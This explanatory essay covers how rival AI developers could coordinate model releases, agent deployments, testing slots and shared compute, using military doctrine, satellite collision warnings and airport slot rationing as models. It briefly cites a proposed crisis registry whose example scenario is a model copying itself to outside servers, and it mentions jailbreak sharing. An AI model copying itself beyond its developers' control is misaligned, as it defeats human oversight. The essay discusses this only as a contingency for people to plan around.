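# Coordinating rival AI developers' deployments and shared computing power without taking control of them

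## What a coordinator without operational control can do

A coordinator is a body that helps several independent parties avoid interfering with one another. Airlines that want the same runway at the same hour use one, as do satellite operators that want neighbouring radio frequencies. The need is newer in artificial intelligence, where competing companies train powerful models, release them within weeks of one another, run them as software workers on the open internet and bid for the same scarce chips. One company's plans can spoil another's even when both are careful, yet no company wants a rival, or a committee of rivals, to decide what its models may do. The question is how much a coordinator can do while each company controls its own models and machines.

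### The parties and how they interfere

The central party is the developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains a model and decides on its release. Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electric power. Some developers own a lot of compute, while others rent it from a compute owner, which may itself be a developer that sells competing models.

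Customers matter because they deploy models too. Deployment means putting a model to use, inside the company or for customers. A bank that builds a developer's model into its help desk has deployed it, and the developer may know little about that decision. Some deployments are agents, AI systems that take actions through software over many steps with little supervision. Outside testers, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR, examine models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.

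These parties can get in each other's way in four ways:

1. Releases can overwhelm the same defenders. Two developers release models that are good at finding software flaws in the same week, and the volunteers who maintain a widely used program receive both floods of bug reports at once.
2. Agents can act on the same outside systems. Two companies' agents work on one open-source project, and each keeps undoing the other's repair because it treats the change as a fault.
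3. Developers can queue for the same testers. Three of them ask one small biology team to examine their models in the same fortnight, and each model gets a third of the time it needs.
4. Developers can make competing claims on the same compute. One needs several thousand chips at short notice to retrain a faulty model, and the data centre has already promised those chips to another company's training run.

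Moving a release date resolves clashes between releases and eases the queue for testers, and the only loss is a delay for some developers. Collisions between AI agents are harder to manage because they can happen within seconds, which leaves no time for a meeting. Sharing compute is harder still, because when there is too little, someone goes without under any schedule.

### A ladder of authority

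Authority over another organisation comes in degrees. Five of them cover most of what rival companies might consider.

| Rung | What the coordinator may order | What a party may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share information | Notice of planned activities, by a set date and in a set form | To discuss the plan or change it |
| 2. Require consultation | A meeting with the affected parties before anyone goes ahead | Every compromise on offer at the meeting |
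| 3. Assign slots by agreed rule | Use of the slot that the rule produces | Anything the rule does not cover, and any new rule |
| 4. Issue binding directions | A particular act on a listed subject, such as a six-day delay | Directions on other subjects, and any new purpose for its assets |
| 5. Take operational control | Any use of the assets: start, stop, move or reassign them | Very little about their use, though it still owns them |

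Suppose developers A and B both plan to release a model with strong hacking skills in the second week of March, and the same few security teams would have to cope with both. At the first rung, each company sends the coordinator a filing, which is a notice of a planned activity. The coordinator compares the two filings and tells both companies that their dates clash, which is all it has the power to do.

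If the coordinator can require consultation, it can also make A and B meet, explain their dates and hear from the security teams, though neither has to change its date. The requirement is meaningless if A can release its model during the meeting, so it needs a short standstill, perhaps a few days, during which neither company releases. This slightly limits the companies' freedom to release, and they should recognise that they are accepting that limit.

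On the third rung, the coordinator allocates release windows, which are periods reserved for one model's release or test. A and B agree beforehand on a rule, such as giving the week to whoever files first, and the coordinator applies it. B may dislike the result but cannot easily complain of favouritism, since the coordinator used hardly any judgement. With the power to issue binding directions, the coordinator can use its own judgement. It can weigh the two cases, decide that B's model would cause the security teams more trouble, and tell B to hold it for six days. B still decides how to comply and how to run the rest of its business.

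Operational control is the power to direct how another party's assets are used. A coordinator with this power could tell B to offer its model only to hospitals, or to shut the model down and free the chips for someone else's work. The coordinator would then be choosing what B's assets are for, which goes beyond keeping B out of A's way.

A joint halt, in which each party stops its own system when a shared trigger is met, doesn't fit neatly on this ladder. Each company keeps control of its own system, as it does on the lower rungs, but the trigger binds it much as a direction from the coordinator would.

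### Coordinating authority in military doctrine

Armed forces have a detailed version of the second rung. An army, a navy and an air force that fight in the same place get in each other's way, and each has its own commander. When full command over all of them would be too much, a superior can give someone coordinating authority, which is the power to require the parties to consult but not to make them agree.

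Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (22 January 2025), a coordinator may "require consultation" between the forces concerned but "does not have the authority to compel agreement". If the parties cannot settle something essential, "the matter is referred to the appointing authority", meaning whoever appointed the coordinator. The November 2021 edition of the Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms has the same wording on consultation and agreement, word for word, but omits the referral. That omission matters because the referral provides a way to settle disputes that the coordinator cannot.

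The best guide to the mechanics is the 2013 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 1*, then the basic doctrine of the American forces and since superseded. A coordinator can work at any level up to a combatant command, a large headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as transport. The order appointing the coordinator specifies the common task and leaves all other relationships as they were. The choice of coordinator depends on the organisations' missions and capabilities, not on their troops, since the authority is "not in any way tied to force assignment". *JP 1* gives the example of a joint security coordinator, who holds this authority among the component commanders for operations in the area that contains the force's bases and supply lines.

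Suppose the army component wants to use a road in that area for fuel convoys on the same night that the air component wants it closed for repairs to a runway crossing. The coordinator can require both staffs to meet and can propose that the convoys go before midnight, but either side can refuse. If one does, the coordinator can't order a solution and takes the dispute to the joint force commander, who can.

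NATO's doctrine for operations, *AJP-3* (August 2025), sets out the sequence more exactly. The coordinator "should" first try to reach essential agreement by discussion, and "shall" refer the matter if that fails. Referral is therefore a duty, even when raising the disagreement would be embarrassing.

Two features of this arrangement limit what AI companies can borrow from it. First, the Joint Chiefs considered coordinating authority more suitable for planning than for operations. It therefore suits release dates and testing slots, which companies plan weeks ahead, but is poorly suited to agents that collide in seconds. Second, according to a notice on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, their public page for these documents, joint doctrine has counted only as official advice since January 2019, with the commander's judgement paramount. The order that appoints the coordinator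 is what binds a unit. For companies, the equivalent would be a charter or a contract, and most of the hard choices would be about its wording.

*JP 1* offers a useful checklist for that wording, although it is meant for one commander supporting another. The order should state the resources committed, the time, place and duration, the relative priority of the work, how much authority the supported side has, and whether the supporting side may depart from the plan in an emergency. The emergency clause looks the most troublesome for AI developers, since each will be tempted to call its own urgent release an emergency.

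### How it differs from operational control and from deconfliction

The Air Force defines operational control as authority to organise and employ forces, assign tasks, designate objectives and give the directions a mission requires. It does not cover logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation or unit training. By analogy, an AI coordinator with operational control could decide where and for whom a model runs, but could not tell the developer how to train its next model or whom to hire. Even the highest level of control therefore falls short of ownership, though companies still have good reasons to fear it.

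Tactical control falls between coordinating authority and operational control, and covers only the detailed direction of movements for a given task. The Joint Chiefs add that it gives no power to change a unit's function. This is close to the fourth rung. A coordinator might tell a company to keep its agents off a struggling website for an hour, but could not put those agents to work for another company's customers.

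The Air Force reserves the word "control" for authority and classes a radar aircraft's guidance of fighters as battle management, although people commonly say that the aircraft controls them. Frequency of contact is therefore a poor guide to who is in charge. A body can send a developer forty messages a day without having operational control, as long as the developer may ignore them all. If the developer would be bound to obey, a body may have operational control even if it has never sent a message.

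Deconfliction means arranging activities so that they do not interfere with each other, without giving them a common goal. Parties can achieve it with or without anyone in authority. For example, the Department of Defense dictionary defines a "coordination level" as an altitude below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly, so that helicopters can use the air beneath. The fixed-wing pilots need not know what the helicopters are doing or approve of it. Another entry describes a line on the map beyond which artillery may fire conventional rounds at any time without further coordination.

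Coordinating authority is useful where no such line exists yet, or where two parties disagree about where it should run. Rival developers could set a simple line themselves, such as a cap on how often any company's agents may call a given public service, and would then hardly need a coordinator for that purpose.

### Why companies refuse the top rung

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. To direct a model's use sensibly, a coordinator would have to know what the model can do, where it runs, how much capacity it takes and which customers depend on it. A competitor would pay well for any of this information. The coordinator's staff would probably come from the industry, and many would go back to it.

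Liability is a less visible problem but perhaps as serious. If a coordinator switches off a model that a hospital uses to sort urgent cases, and a patient is harmed, the hospital will seek compensation from the developer it has a contract with. The developer will say that the coordinator made the decision, and the coordinator may have neither the money nor the insurance to pay. Wrongly leaving a model running is as awkward, because a developer that has lost control of its model will not want to be liable for what the model does afterwards.

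A body that can decide when each rival sells, and with how much compute, can decide who wins. Each company will suspect that the body favors the others, and competition authorities will wonder whether the companies are using it together to restrict supply.

The behaviour of military allies suggests that these objections would remain even if the developers had considerable goodwill toward each other. NATO's members have a treaty, a shared command and shared enemies, yet under *AJP-3* they keep ownership of their forces and transfer authority over them only on conditions that each nation sets, such as function, time and place. The personnel stay under the full command of the country that sent them, and the receiving commander has to plan around the restrictions. A commander given operational control may use the forces only within the approved plan and has to keep the contributed units intact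 unless the parties agree otherwise. A company is unlikely to give a competitor more authority than these allies give each other.

### Why the bottom rung may be too weak

Sharing information takes little effort and offends nobody, so groups of rivals tend to start there. Sometimes it is enough, but often their plans still conflict even though everyone is better informed.

Sharing information may not prevent a collision between two companies' releases if most of the damage would fall on others. Suppose, for illustration, that moving a release by a week costs a company $10 million in lost sales, and that a collision costs each company $4 million and outside defenders $30 million. The total loss is $38 million if both companies go ahead and $10 million if one moves. But even a company that knows all these figures will go ahead whatever the other does, because a collision costs it $4 million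 and moving costs it $10 million.

If each company's own loss from a collision rises to 14 million, each would rather move than collide, but would still prefer that the other move, and the two may hold out against each other until release day. An agreed rule is enough to settle this. Once the rule puts B second and A keeps its date, B does best by moving, without anyone forcing it. In the earlier case, B would gain 6 million by breaking the rule, so getting it to comply would take a larger penalty, a binding direction, or B's confidence that A will give way next time.

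Weak coordination can also do harm. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Streamlining US Army Security Cooperation* argues that the way the US Army organises its work with foreign partner forces creates a "false sense of coordination" that undermines real coordination. New commanders arrive with high hopes of change, but the structure continues to frustrate them. One of the article's three proposed remedies is to name a single headquarters as coordinating authority for a region. The argument rests on experience rather than measurement, but the same thing could plausibly happen among AI developers. A monthly call where everyone reads out their plans may wrongly convince governments, and the companies themselves, that somebody is dealing with the clashes.

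### The missing superior

So a coordinator of rivals needs more than the first rung and will not get the fifth, operational control. In its usual military form, the second rung, coordinating authority, depends on the fifth, which makes it a less natural compromise than it looks. Two staffs who cannot agree about a road know that a general who commands them both will otherwise decide, and may well do so in a way that neither likes, so each has a reason to bargain in earnest. *JP 1* even includes the power to designate coordinating authorities among the powers of operational control.

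Rival companies usually have no such general. A government can act as a superior on some subjects for the firms within its reach, but not for a developer in another country that ignores its orders. A coordinator cannot supply the missing authority itself. Under NATO's doctrine, a delegated authority can never exceed the one its issuer held. By the same logic, a body that companies set up among themselves has only the authority they give it, and only for as long as they choose to give it.

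Some military arrangements are looser. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a training paper, notes that a coalition under a lead nation normally leaves each country's forces under national command, as in the 1991 war against Iraq. It also describes a general shift from insisting on a single commander to seeking "unity of effort" among partners with their own powers and limits. In one of its examples, the counter-smuggling Joint Interagency Task Force South, the armed forces cannot make arrests but partner agencies can. AI companies are in a similar position in that a developer can retrain a model, a compute owner can cut its power and a customer can stop using it, but none of them can do all three. However, developers compete with each other, whereas the American agencies in the task force answer to one president and the coalition partners of 1991 were fighting the same enemy.

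The doctrine comes closest to coordination by consent in *JP 1*, which allows active and reserve forces working with civilian agencies to create and modify coordinating authority through a memorandum of agreement. The reserves include the National Guard, whose units normally answer to state governors until the federal government mobilises them, so the parties to such a memorandum may answer to different authorities. According to NATO doctrine, coordination and deconfliction may be the best a commander can achieve with organisations outside the command structure, and intent has to be negotiated with them.

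A memorandum between companies would need a substitute for a general's power to settle disputes. It would have to set a timetable for escalating unresolved disputes to someone with more authority. The military definition contains no timetable and hardly needs one, since a superior can step in at any time. The memorandum would also have to set a default outcome in case the parties do not agree by the deadline. If the default lets both releases go ahead, the company that wants to go ahead has no reason to negotiate. If it makes both wait, the company with less to lose from waiting can demand concessions from the other.

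## Sharing enough information to detect conflicts

Rivals cannot bargain over a conflict until someone notices it. Each developer knows its own plans but little about the others', so the coordinator depends on their filings. These need enough detail to reveal conflicts, but not so much that a company refuses to share them with outsiders.

### What a developer would file

Five entries would probably be enough. Developer A from the earlier example, whose model with strong hacking skills is due in March, might file this:

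| Entry | Developer A's filing | Why the coordinator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Public release of a new model | Releases, tests and agents clash in different ways |
| Time | Second week of March | To find overlapping dates |
| Systems touched | Widely used open-source software, which customers will scan for flaws | To find out who else will be working there |
| Capability class | Hacking, high | To estimate the load on defenders |
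| Contact | A duty officer's phone, staffed day and night | To reach someone who can act |

Companies will most resist naming the systems their deployments touch, but that entry matters most for agents. Because agents work continuously, rather than being released on a single date, they would need a standing filing that lists the outside systems they use regularly, roughly how many requests they send, and the date of any large change. Such a filing can show that two companies' agents work on the same project, which gives their engineers time to agree on who repairs what, though it can't predict exactly when the agents will undo each other's work.

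The coordinator flags two filings when their dates overlap and they draw on the same thing, such as a website, a group of volunteers, a testing team or a block of chips. Forty live filings make 780 pairs, which a computer can compare instantly. Deciding how close the dates must be is harder. If any two releases in the same month trigger a warning, people will stop reading the warnings. If only identical dates count, the coordinator will miss two models that come out on a Friday and the following Monday and overload the same maintainers.

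The coordinator warns both developers, telling them what the conflict is, the dates involved and whom to contact at the other company. It is less clear whether the coordinator should also warn the outsiders who would bear most of the damage, such as maintainers. They can prepare only if they know what is coming, but each additional person who knows a release date could leak it. As a compromise, the coordinator might tell them the week and the likely load without naming the companies.

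A warned developer may refuse to change anything, but the charter can still oblige it to answer. Within a fixed time, perhaps a day for a release some weeks off and an hour for agents already running, a named person would confirm having read the warning and state whether the developer will keep or change its plan. A developer that changes its plan files the new one, because the new date may clash with another developer's. A developer that keeps its plan promises to give notice before departing from it. Satellite operators have found in practice that the other side can plan around such a promise, even if it looks like a refusal to help.

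### How satellite operators pool their orbits

Satellite operators in the geostationary belt, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, began sharing data through a prototype centre in early 2008. The Center for Space Standards & Innovation ran the prototype. According to Kelso, an analyst there, by early 2010 it served 20 operators from more than a dozen countries and automatically screened 300 satellites for close approaches twice a day. The Space Data Association, a non-profit that operators founded in 2009, then built a permanent version.

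Members send the association their ephemerides, which are tables of each satellite's predicted positions over time, including the manoeuvres they plan. The planned manoeuvres are the valuable part because radar can track a satellite's present path but can't detect its owner's plans to change it. The association's system combines the members' tables with outside sensor readings and public catalogues, looks for close approaches and warns the operators concerned. Members can also have a planned manoeuvre checked before they carry it out.

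Because its members compete with one another, the Space Data Association protects their data with legal agreements and has contracted an outside company, GMV, to run the computer system (*SDA Selects GMV to Deliver Next Generation Safety of Spaceflight System*, 2025). According to the association's *Who are the SDA* (2026), no member's information leaves the association without that member's consent, and an alert discloses only the minimum that safety requires. Chan, the association's chairman, adds in the presentation *Space Data Association* (2024) that the legal agreements restrict the data to its intended purposes and give members a way to enforce this.

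Chan also described how the association checks data quality. It independently verifies a member's data when the member joins and once a year after that, to confirm that the operator has converted its figures to the common frame of reference and time system and to find faults in its sensors and processing. Much bad data comes from honest mistakes, and an AI coordinator should expect the same. One company may rate a hacking capability "high" while another rates it "moderate", and the mismatch may remain until somebody compares their ratings.

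The association is well run, but participation is voluntary and its coverage is limited. In 2024, after fifteen years, its 32 participants had 287 satellites in the geostationary belt, where it started, or 51% of those active there. They had another 445 in lower orbits, only a small part of the traffic there. Outside tracking, such as radar, fills some of the gap, but nothing comparable exists for models running in a private data centre.

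### Aeolus and Starlink 44

A collision warning identifies the two objects and gives the time of closest approach, the expected distance between them and the uncertainty in their positions. Operators use this information to calculate the probability of a collision, though not all in the same way, and decide for themselves whether to move. *OSC & EUSST Study Opportunities for International SSA Information Sharing*, the Office of Space Commerce's comparison of the American and European warning services, lists the assumed size of the spacecraft, the space weather data and the probability formula among the details that the two services could usefully compare.

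In late August 2019 the US Air Force squadron that tracks objects in orbit sent out data suggesting that two satellites might collide on Monday 2 September. They were Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite belonging to the European Space Agency (ESA), and Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first 60 internet satellites. ESA contacted the Starlink team on Wednesday 28 August, and they replied within a day that they had no plans to act (ESA, 2019). ESA moves a satellite when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. The estimate passed that level on Thursday evening and was about 1 in 1,000 by Sunday. On Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter, Aeolus fired its thrusters three times to pass 350 metres higher.

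SpaceX's account, quoted in full in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, fits this and explains the silence. When the teams exchanged emails on Wednesday, the probability was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX says both sides thought a manoeuvre unnecessary. The estimate then rose 75-fold. ESA wrote again, but a bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the messages. SpaceX said that if the operator had seen them, the two teams would have worked out together which satellite should move.

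So detection worked, but the response to the warning failed. ESA later explained that it could still act safely because SpaceX had told it early on that the Starlink satellite would stay where the models expected it. But that assurance was several days old, and SpaceX had given it when the risk was far lower. If a Starlink engineer had noticed the new figures on Sunday night and raised that satellite too, the two might have moved into each other's path. An AI coordinator could guard against this with two rules: an answer expires when the facts behind it change materially, and the coordinator phones the duty officer if nobody replies. Holger Krag, then ESA's head of space safety, said that without traffic rules, avoiding a collision "depends entirely on the pragmatism of the operators involved".

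### The American civil warning service

The Air Force wanted to stop dealing with civilian operators and concentrate on military work, and a 2018 presidential directive moved the civilian work to the Department of Commerce. The replacement system, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), was still a pilot in August 2026, a delay that *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) attributes to funding. The administration had asked Congress for $11 million for the responsible office in fiscal 2027, compared with $52.5 million the year before. According to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*, the office's director told a House subcommittee that the work would continue and that the office was considering user fees and a contractor-owned system. An industry source told FedScoop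 that the system was already effectively operational, though not officially.

Operators still want the service. The pilot grew from 17 organisations in February 2026 to 87 in October, with more than 11,380 satellites between them, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space*. Twelve governments also have accounts. These are read-only and let each government see the orbit data and warnings for its own country's satellites, according to the office's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions*. If governments insisted on seeing AI developers' filings, developers could copy this arrangement, which would let officials see their own firms' plans without having a say in them. The office also runs TraCSS alongside the military service, so that operators can get used to the new system before the old one stops its routine warnings. This overlap is sensible, though it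 means paying for both systems.

Whether sharing should stay voluntary is in dispute. *Collisions in space are a growing concern* (Wattles, 2026) explains that satellite operators withheld live location data for years, probably to protect privacy and proprietary information, though most are now comfortable sharing it. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites because it controls radio spectrum, scheduled a vote for 22 July 2026 on rules that would require operators to share accurate and timely data. Most of the industry supported the rules. The two senior members of the House science committee, one from each party, objected that the Commission had no authority over space safety. In October, SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026) reported that SpaceX ranked unshared orbit data as the main collision hazard in low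 orbit, so the operators that don't share remain a concern even though most do.

### Hiding plans from competitors

A release date is more sensitive than a satellite's orbit, which anyone with a good radar can measure. Developers have three main ways to limit what they reveal.

The Space Data Association's solution is a neutral data holder. Each rival sees only the warnings that concern it, while the holder sees every filing and can weigh awkward cases and phone people. Developers have to trust the holder, and a single store of all their plans would attract thieves. The holder needs good security, staff who agree not to join a developer for some time after they leave, and an income that doesn't come mainly from one member.

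Coarse categories hide detail even from whoever holds the filings. A developer files "hacking, high" without its test scores, and "March" without the week. This is simple to do, but it produces false alarms. If two developers each pick one of a month's four weeks at random, they collide a quarter of the time. If both file only the month, the coordinator has to warn them every time, and three in four warnings are false. Each false warning also gives both companies information about a rival's plans, so vaguer filings can leak more.

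Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find where their plans overlap without revealing the rest to anyone. In a simplified version with small numbers, companies A and B agree on public codes for the second week of March: 4 for a package library, 9 for a code-hosting site, and 13 for a weather service. A plans to send agents to 4 and 9, and B to 4 and 13. Each company picks a secret power, 3 for A and 5 for B, and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23.

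1. A raises its codes to the power 3 and sends B the results, 18 and 16.
2. B raises its codes to the power 5 and sends A the results, 12 and 4.
3. B raises A's numbers to the power 5 and returns 3 and 6, in the same order.
4. A raises B's numbers to the power 3, gets 3 and 18, and sends these back in order too.

The number 3 appears in both final lists, because raising 4 to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same remainder as raising it to the power 5 and then 3. Both companies now know that they share the package library. A also knows that B has one other plan, but not what it is. With a number as small as 23, A could find B's secret by trying every power, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

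The method finds only exact matches, so companies would need a common list of names. They would also have to enter neighbouring weeks, because if A entered the second week of March and B the third, the method would find no match. A dishonest company could enter every code on the list and learn its rival's whole plan from the matches. A cap on entries would limit this, as would an auditor with the right to ask whether a company's agents went where it had entered them.

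A neutral holder with fairly coarse entries seems better suited to filings about releases, because releases are few and need judgement. The mathematical method may be worth the trouble for filings about agents' targets, which are numerous, precise and easy to put on a standard list.

### What AI developers share now

The closest thing AI companies have to a pool is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information on three subjects, listed in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to break in and steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

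The members have used it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and announces a pilot to include companies outside the Forum. It doesn't give figures for how much the members shared or how quickly, and the judgement that sharing made their models safer is the Forum's own. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which an outsider violates a model's terms of use by training a weaker model on its answers.

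These three subjects are the easy ones, since every member loses when a jailbreak spreads or an outsider copies its model. None of them covers a release date, a testing slot or the websites that a company's agents will visit, so two members could keep to the agreement and still flood the same maintainers in the same week. Exchanging plans also raises competition-law questions. Even for security information, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), asked Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export law allows. Meserole also wanted clarity on when the public could see what companies volunteer to government agencies, which affects whether a public body could hold filings at all.

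California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Either deadline may suit a regulator who wants to know what went wrong, but neither helps prevent a clash, because the reporting period starts only after the harm or near miss.

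The two systems can also interfere with each other. In slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum advised against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting duties. If a coordinator's warning could start a company's 72-hour reporting deadline, its lawyers would prefer that it never receive one. A charter can reduce the problem by limiting filings to future plans and leaving incidents to the official channel. But Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, point out that private companies hold most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, and want developers to share more of it with governments before a crisis. A scheme designed to avoid every reporting duty would do little to achieve this.

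### Filing responses to a crisis in advance

Filings of planned activity don't cover unplanned events. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry for these. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios, and a public authority would keep the registry. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file the action they would take in each scenario, the threshold that would trigger it, and the resources they have set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be public while the filings stayed with the parties involved.

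Mengesha thinks current safety policies don't address a model that copies itself to outside servers but then fails to improve itself. In its filing, a developer might plan for the cloud provider to freeze the account within an hour, while the provider might plan to freeze accounts only on a court order. Each plan is reasonable, but they fail together, and the companies would discover this in a meeting months before an incident.

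Mengesha's evidence that a registry would help includes experiments based on climate change, in which groups pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When players don't know where the tipping point lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. The paper attributes this to players giving up because they are unsure what others will do. A registry would reduce that uncertainty but not the uncertainty about the tipping point, so the experiments only partly support the proposal.

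Companies that make good filings could receive lighter regulation, access to public compute or eligibility for government contracts. Companies would also post bonds and forfeit them if their trigger was met and they did nothing. The bond seems the strongest part of the design, though it would need someone with the authority to decide whether the trigger had been met.

Mengesha acknowledges several ways the registry could go wrong. The scenarios may be too narrow to catch a new kind of crisis or too broad to prepare for. Companies may file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and everyone may then mistake a full registry for readiness. Companies could also push the panel to leave out inconvenient scenarios, and officials could push it to add some that enlarge their own powers. Mengesha proposes starting small, with willing filers, a reviewing body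 and regular rehearsals, and revising the design as people learn. Rehearsals would probably help the most, since they would make it hard for a company to hide that it can't carry out its plan.

### Late, vague and false filings

A company may file late for ordinary reasons. Launch dates slip, managers disagree, and developers often don't know what a new model can do until testing is nearly over. It may also delay on purpose, because a rival that learns the date early may rush to release its own model first. Companies also have reasons to be vague. Mengesha observes that codified triggers limit managers' discretion and that ambiguity preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A false filing might hide a dangerous capability, mislead rivals about the launch date, or reserve a testing slot that the company doesn't need.

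The coordinator can discourage vague entries by interpreting them as broadly as possible. A developer that gives its date as "spring" would then have to answer a warning about every release between March and May. Lateness is easy to measure afterward, so the coordinator could publish each company's average notice period or delay late filers' access to other companies' warnings.

False filings are harder to catch, but several parties would have some of the evidence. The release shows whether the date was right, and outside testers can compare the model with the capability class in the filing. Websites keep logs of visiting agents, though some agents may not identify themselves. The owner of rented compute knows roughly how much a developer is using, but not what it is used for. Employees know the most, so a confidential line for them may be more useful than any audit. The satellite association's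 yearly checks suggest treating a first discrepancy as a mistake and asking for a correction, because a company that expects punishment for every error will disclose as little as it can.

Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to detect. They have no release date, no customers and perhaps no outside testers, and if they run on the developer's own machines, no cloud provider can see how much computing power they use. Unless an employee discloses such a model, outsiders may first learn of it when its agents appear in another organization's logs.

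## Assigning release windows and testing slots by rule

An agreed rule can end a standoff between two developers, but it has to set who goes first and what happens when someone drops out, and give developers a reason to admit that they are dropping out. Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, have used such a rule since 1998.

### How an airport shares out scarce landing slots

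When bad weather is expected to cut the number of planes an airport can land, the FAA starts a ground delay program, usually hours ahead. It holds flights at their departure airports so that they don't have to circle over their destination. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) gives the example of an airport that normally lands 60 flights an hour but can land only 30 in a storm. Sixty one-minute slots become thirty two-minute slots, and the airlines that held the original sixty have to share them.

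Ball, Vossen and Hoffman (2003), in *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making*, break the process into three steps, and control passes back and forth between the FAA and the airlines:

1. The FAA rations the slots by schedule. The flight that was tenth in the original timetable gets the tenth of the new, longer slots.
2. Each airline rearranges its flights within its own slots. It can cancel a half-empty flight, for instance, and move a full one into the gap.
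3. The FAA "compresses" the queue. It moves flights up into slots that their owners can't use, and gives each of those owners a later slot in return. It typically repeats this every hour as news comes in.

Each airline decides which of its flights matters most, so the FAA doesn't need to know. An AI coordinator could likewise let a developer with two models in the queue decide which goes first.

The FAA's earlier method, the Grover–Jack algorithm, ranked flights by when airlines reported they could depart. Suppose one flight is due every minute and a storm cuts landings to one every two minutes. The flight due tenth would land at minute 20. Then its crew finds a fault that takes ten minutes to fix, so the plane can still land at minute 20. If the airline reports the fault, the old method treats the flight as if it were due at minute 20 and puts it behind the nine flights due in between, so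 it lands at minute 38 at the earliest. Airlines called this the double penalty, and by the FAA's own account they didn't report news that would hurt them. Under rationing by schedule, the flight stays tenth whatever its airline reports.

Airlines treat a rationed slot as their own property. Schummer and Vohra quote the operations researchers Vossen and Ball, who found a general consensus among airlines that this is a fair way to divide capacity. In *Slot Trading Opportunities in Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* (2006), Vossen and Ball treat compression as an exchange of slots between airlines and look for ways to give them more control over it. Airlines can already propose trades to one another, but the procedure is cumbersome.

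The airline industry has avoided a cash market in slots, partly because flights to small communities would lose out and airlines would have a reason to hoard slots for resale. An auction of testing slots would raise the same objections, with small developers losing out instead of small communities. Each bid would also reveal how much the bidder valued an early release.

### A laboratory's queue before and after compression

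Suppose a testing laboratory that normally takes one model every five days loses half its staff to another project and can take only one every ten. Four developers filed their dates before the shortage: A for 1 March, B for 6 March, C for 11 March and D for 16 March. Rationing by schedule keeps that order and spreads the tests out to 1, 11, 21 and 31 March. Then B finds a serious fault in its model and withdraws. The coordinator compresses the queue as follows:

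1. It takes the earliest empty slot, 11 March, which still belongs to B.
2. It checks whether B has another model, further down the queue, that could use the slot. B has none.
3. It looks for the next model in the queue that will be ready by then. C's will be, so C moves up, and B receives C's old slot of 21 March in exchange.
4. It repeats the check for 21 March. B still has nothing to test, so D moves up and B receives 31 March.
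5. Nobody is waiting behind D, so the coordinator stops.

| Test begins | After rationing | After B withdraws | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A | A | A |
| 11 March | B | Empty (B's slot) | C |
| 21 March | C | C | D |
| 31 March | D | D | Empty (B's slot) |

C and D each gain ten days, and the laboratory isn't idle in the middle of March. If B repairs its model by the end of the month, it can test on 31 March, ahead of any developer that files later, so it has a good reason to report the problem early. If B had lost its claim by withdrawing, it might have kept 11 March in the hope of a quick repair, and the laboratory might not have learned of the problem until that morning.

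Rationing by schedule works only if participants can't change the schedule to gain an advantage during a shortage. Airlines publish their timetables months ahead and sell tickets for them, so an airline can't easily claim a false early arrival time. A developer's filing, by contrast, is only its own statement of its plans, and a developer that expects a crowded March will be tempted to file for 1 March whether or not its model will be ready. The coordinator could reduce this by closing the list on a fixed date each quarter and limiting the number of filings per developer. It could also compare each filing with the date the model actually arrived, and move developers that repeatedly file too early down the next list.

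### What researchers have proved about honest reporting

Schummer and Vohra proved that an airline can't gain under compression by misreporting when a flight could arrive. Compression only moves a flight to an earlier slot, and only to one that its airline says the flight can reach. An airline that reports too late a time may therefore miss a slot that the flight could have used, while any slot it gains by reporting too early a time is one that the flight can't reach. In the laboratory's queue, D would lose 21 March by claiming that its model won't be ready until the 25th, and would gain nothing by claiming the 5th, because C is ahead of it.

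The proof assumes that an airline counts itself better off only if at least one of its flights gets an earlier slot and none gets a later one. A developer might accept a delay to a minor model to speed up its main one, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of trade. The gap is smaller than it seems, since the developer can make many such trades by swapping its own slots.

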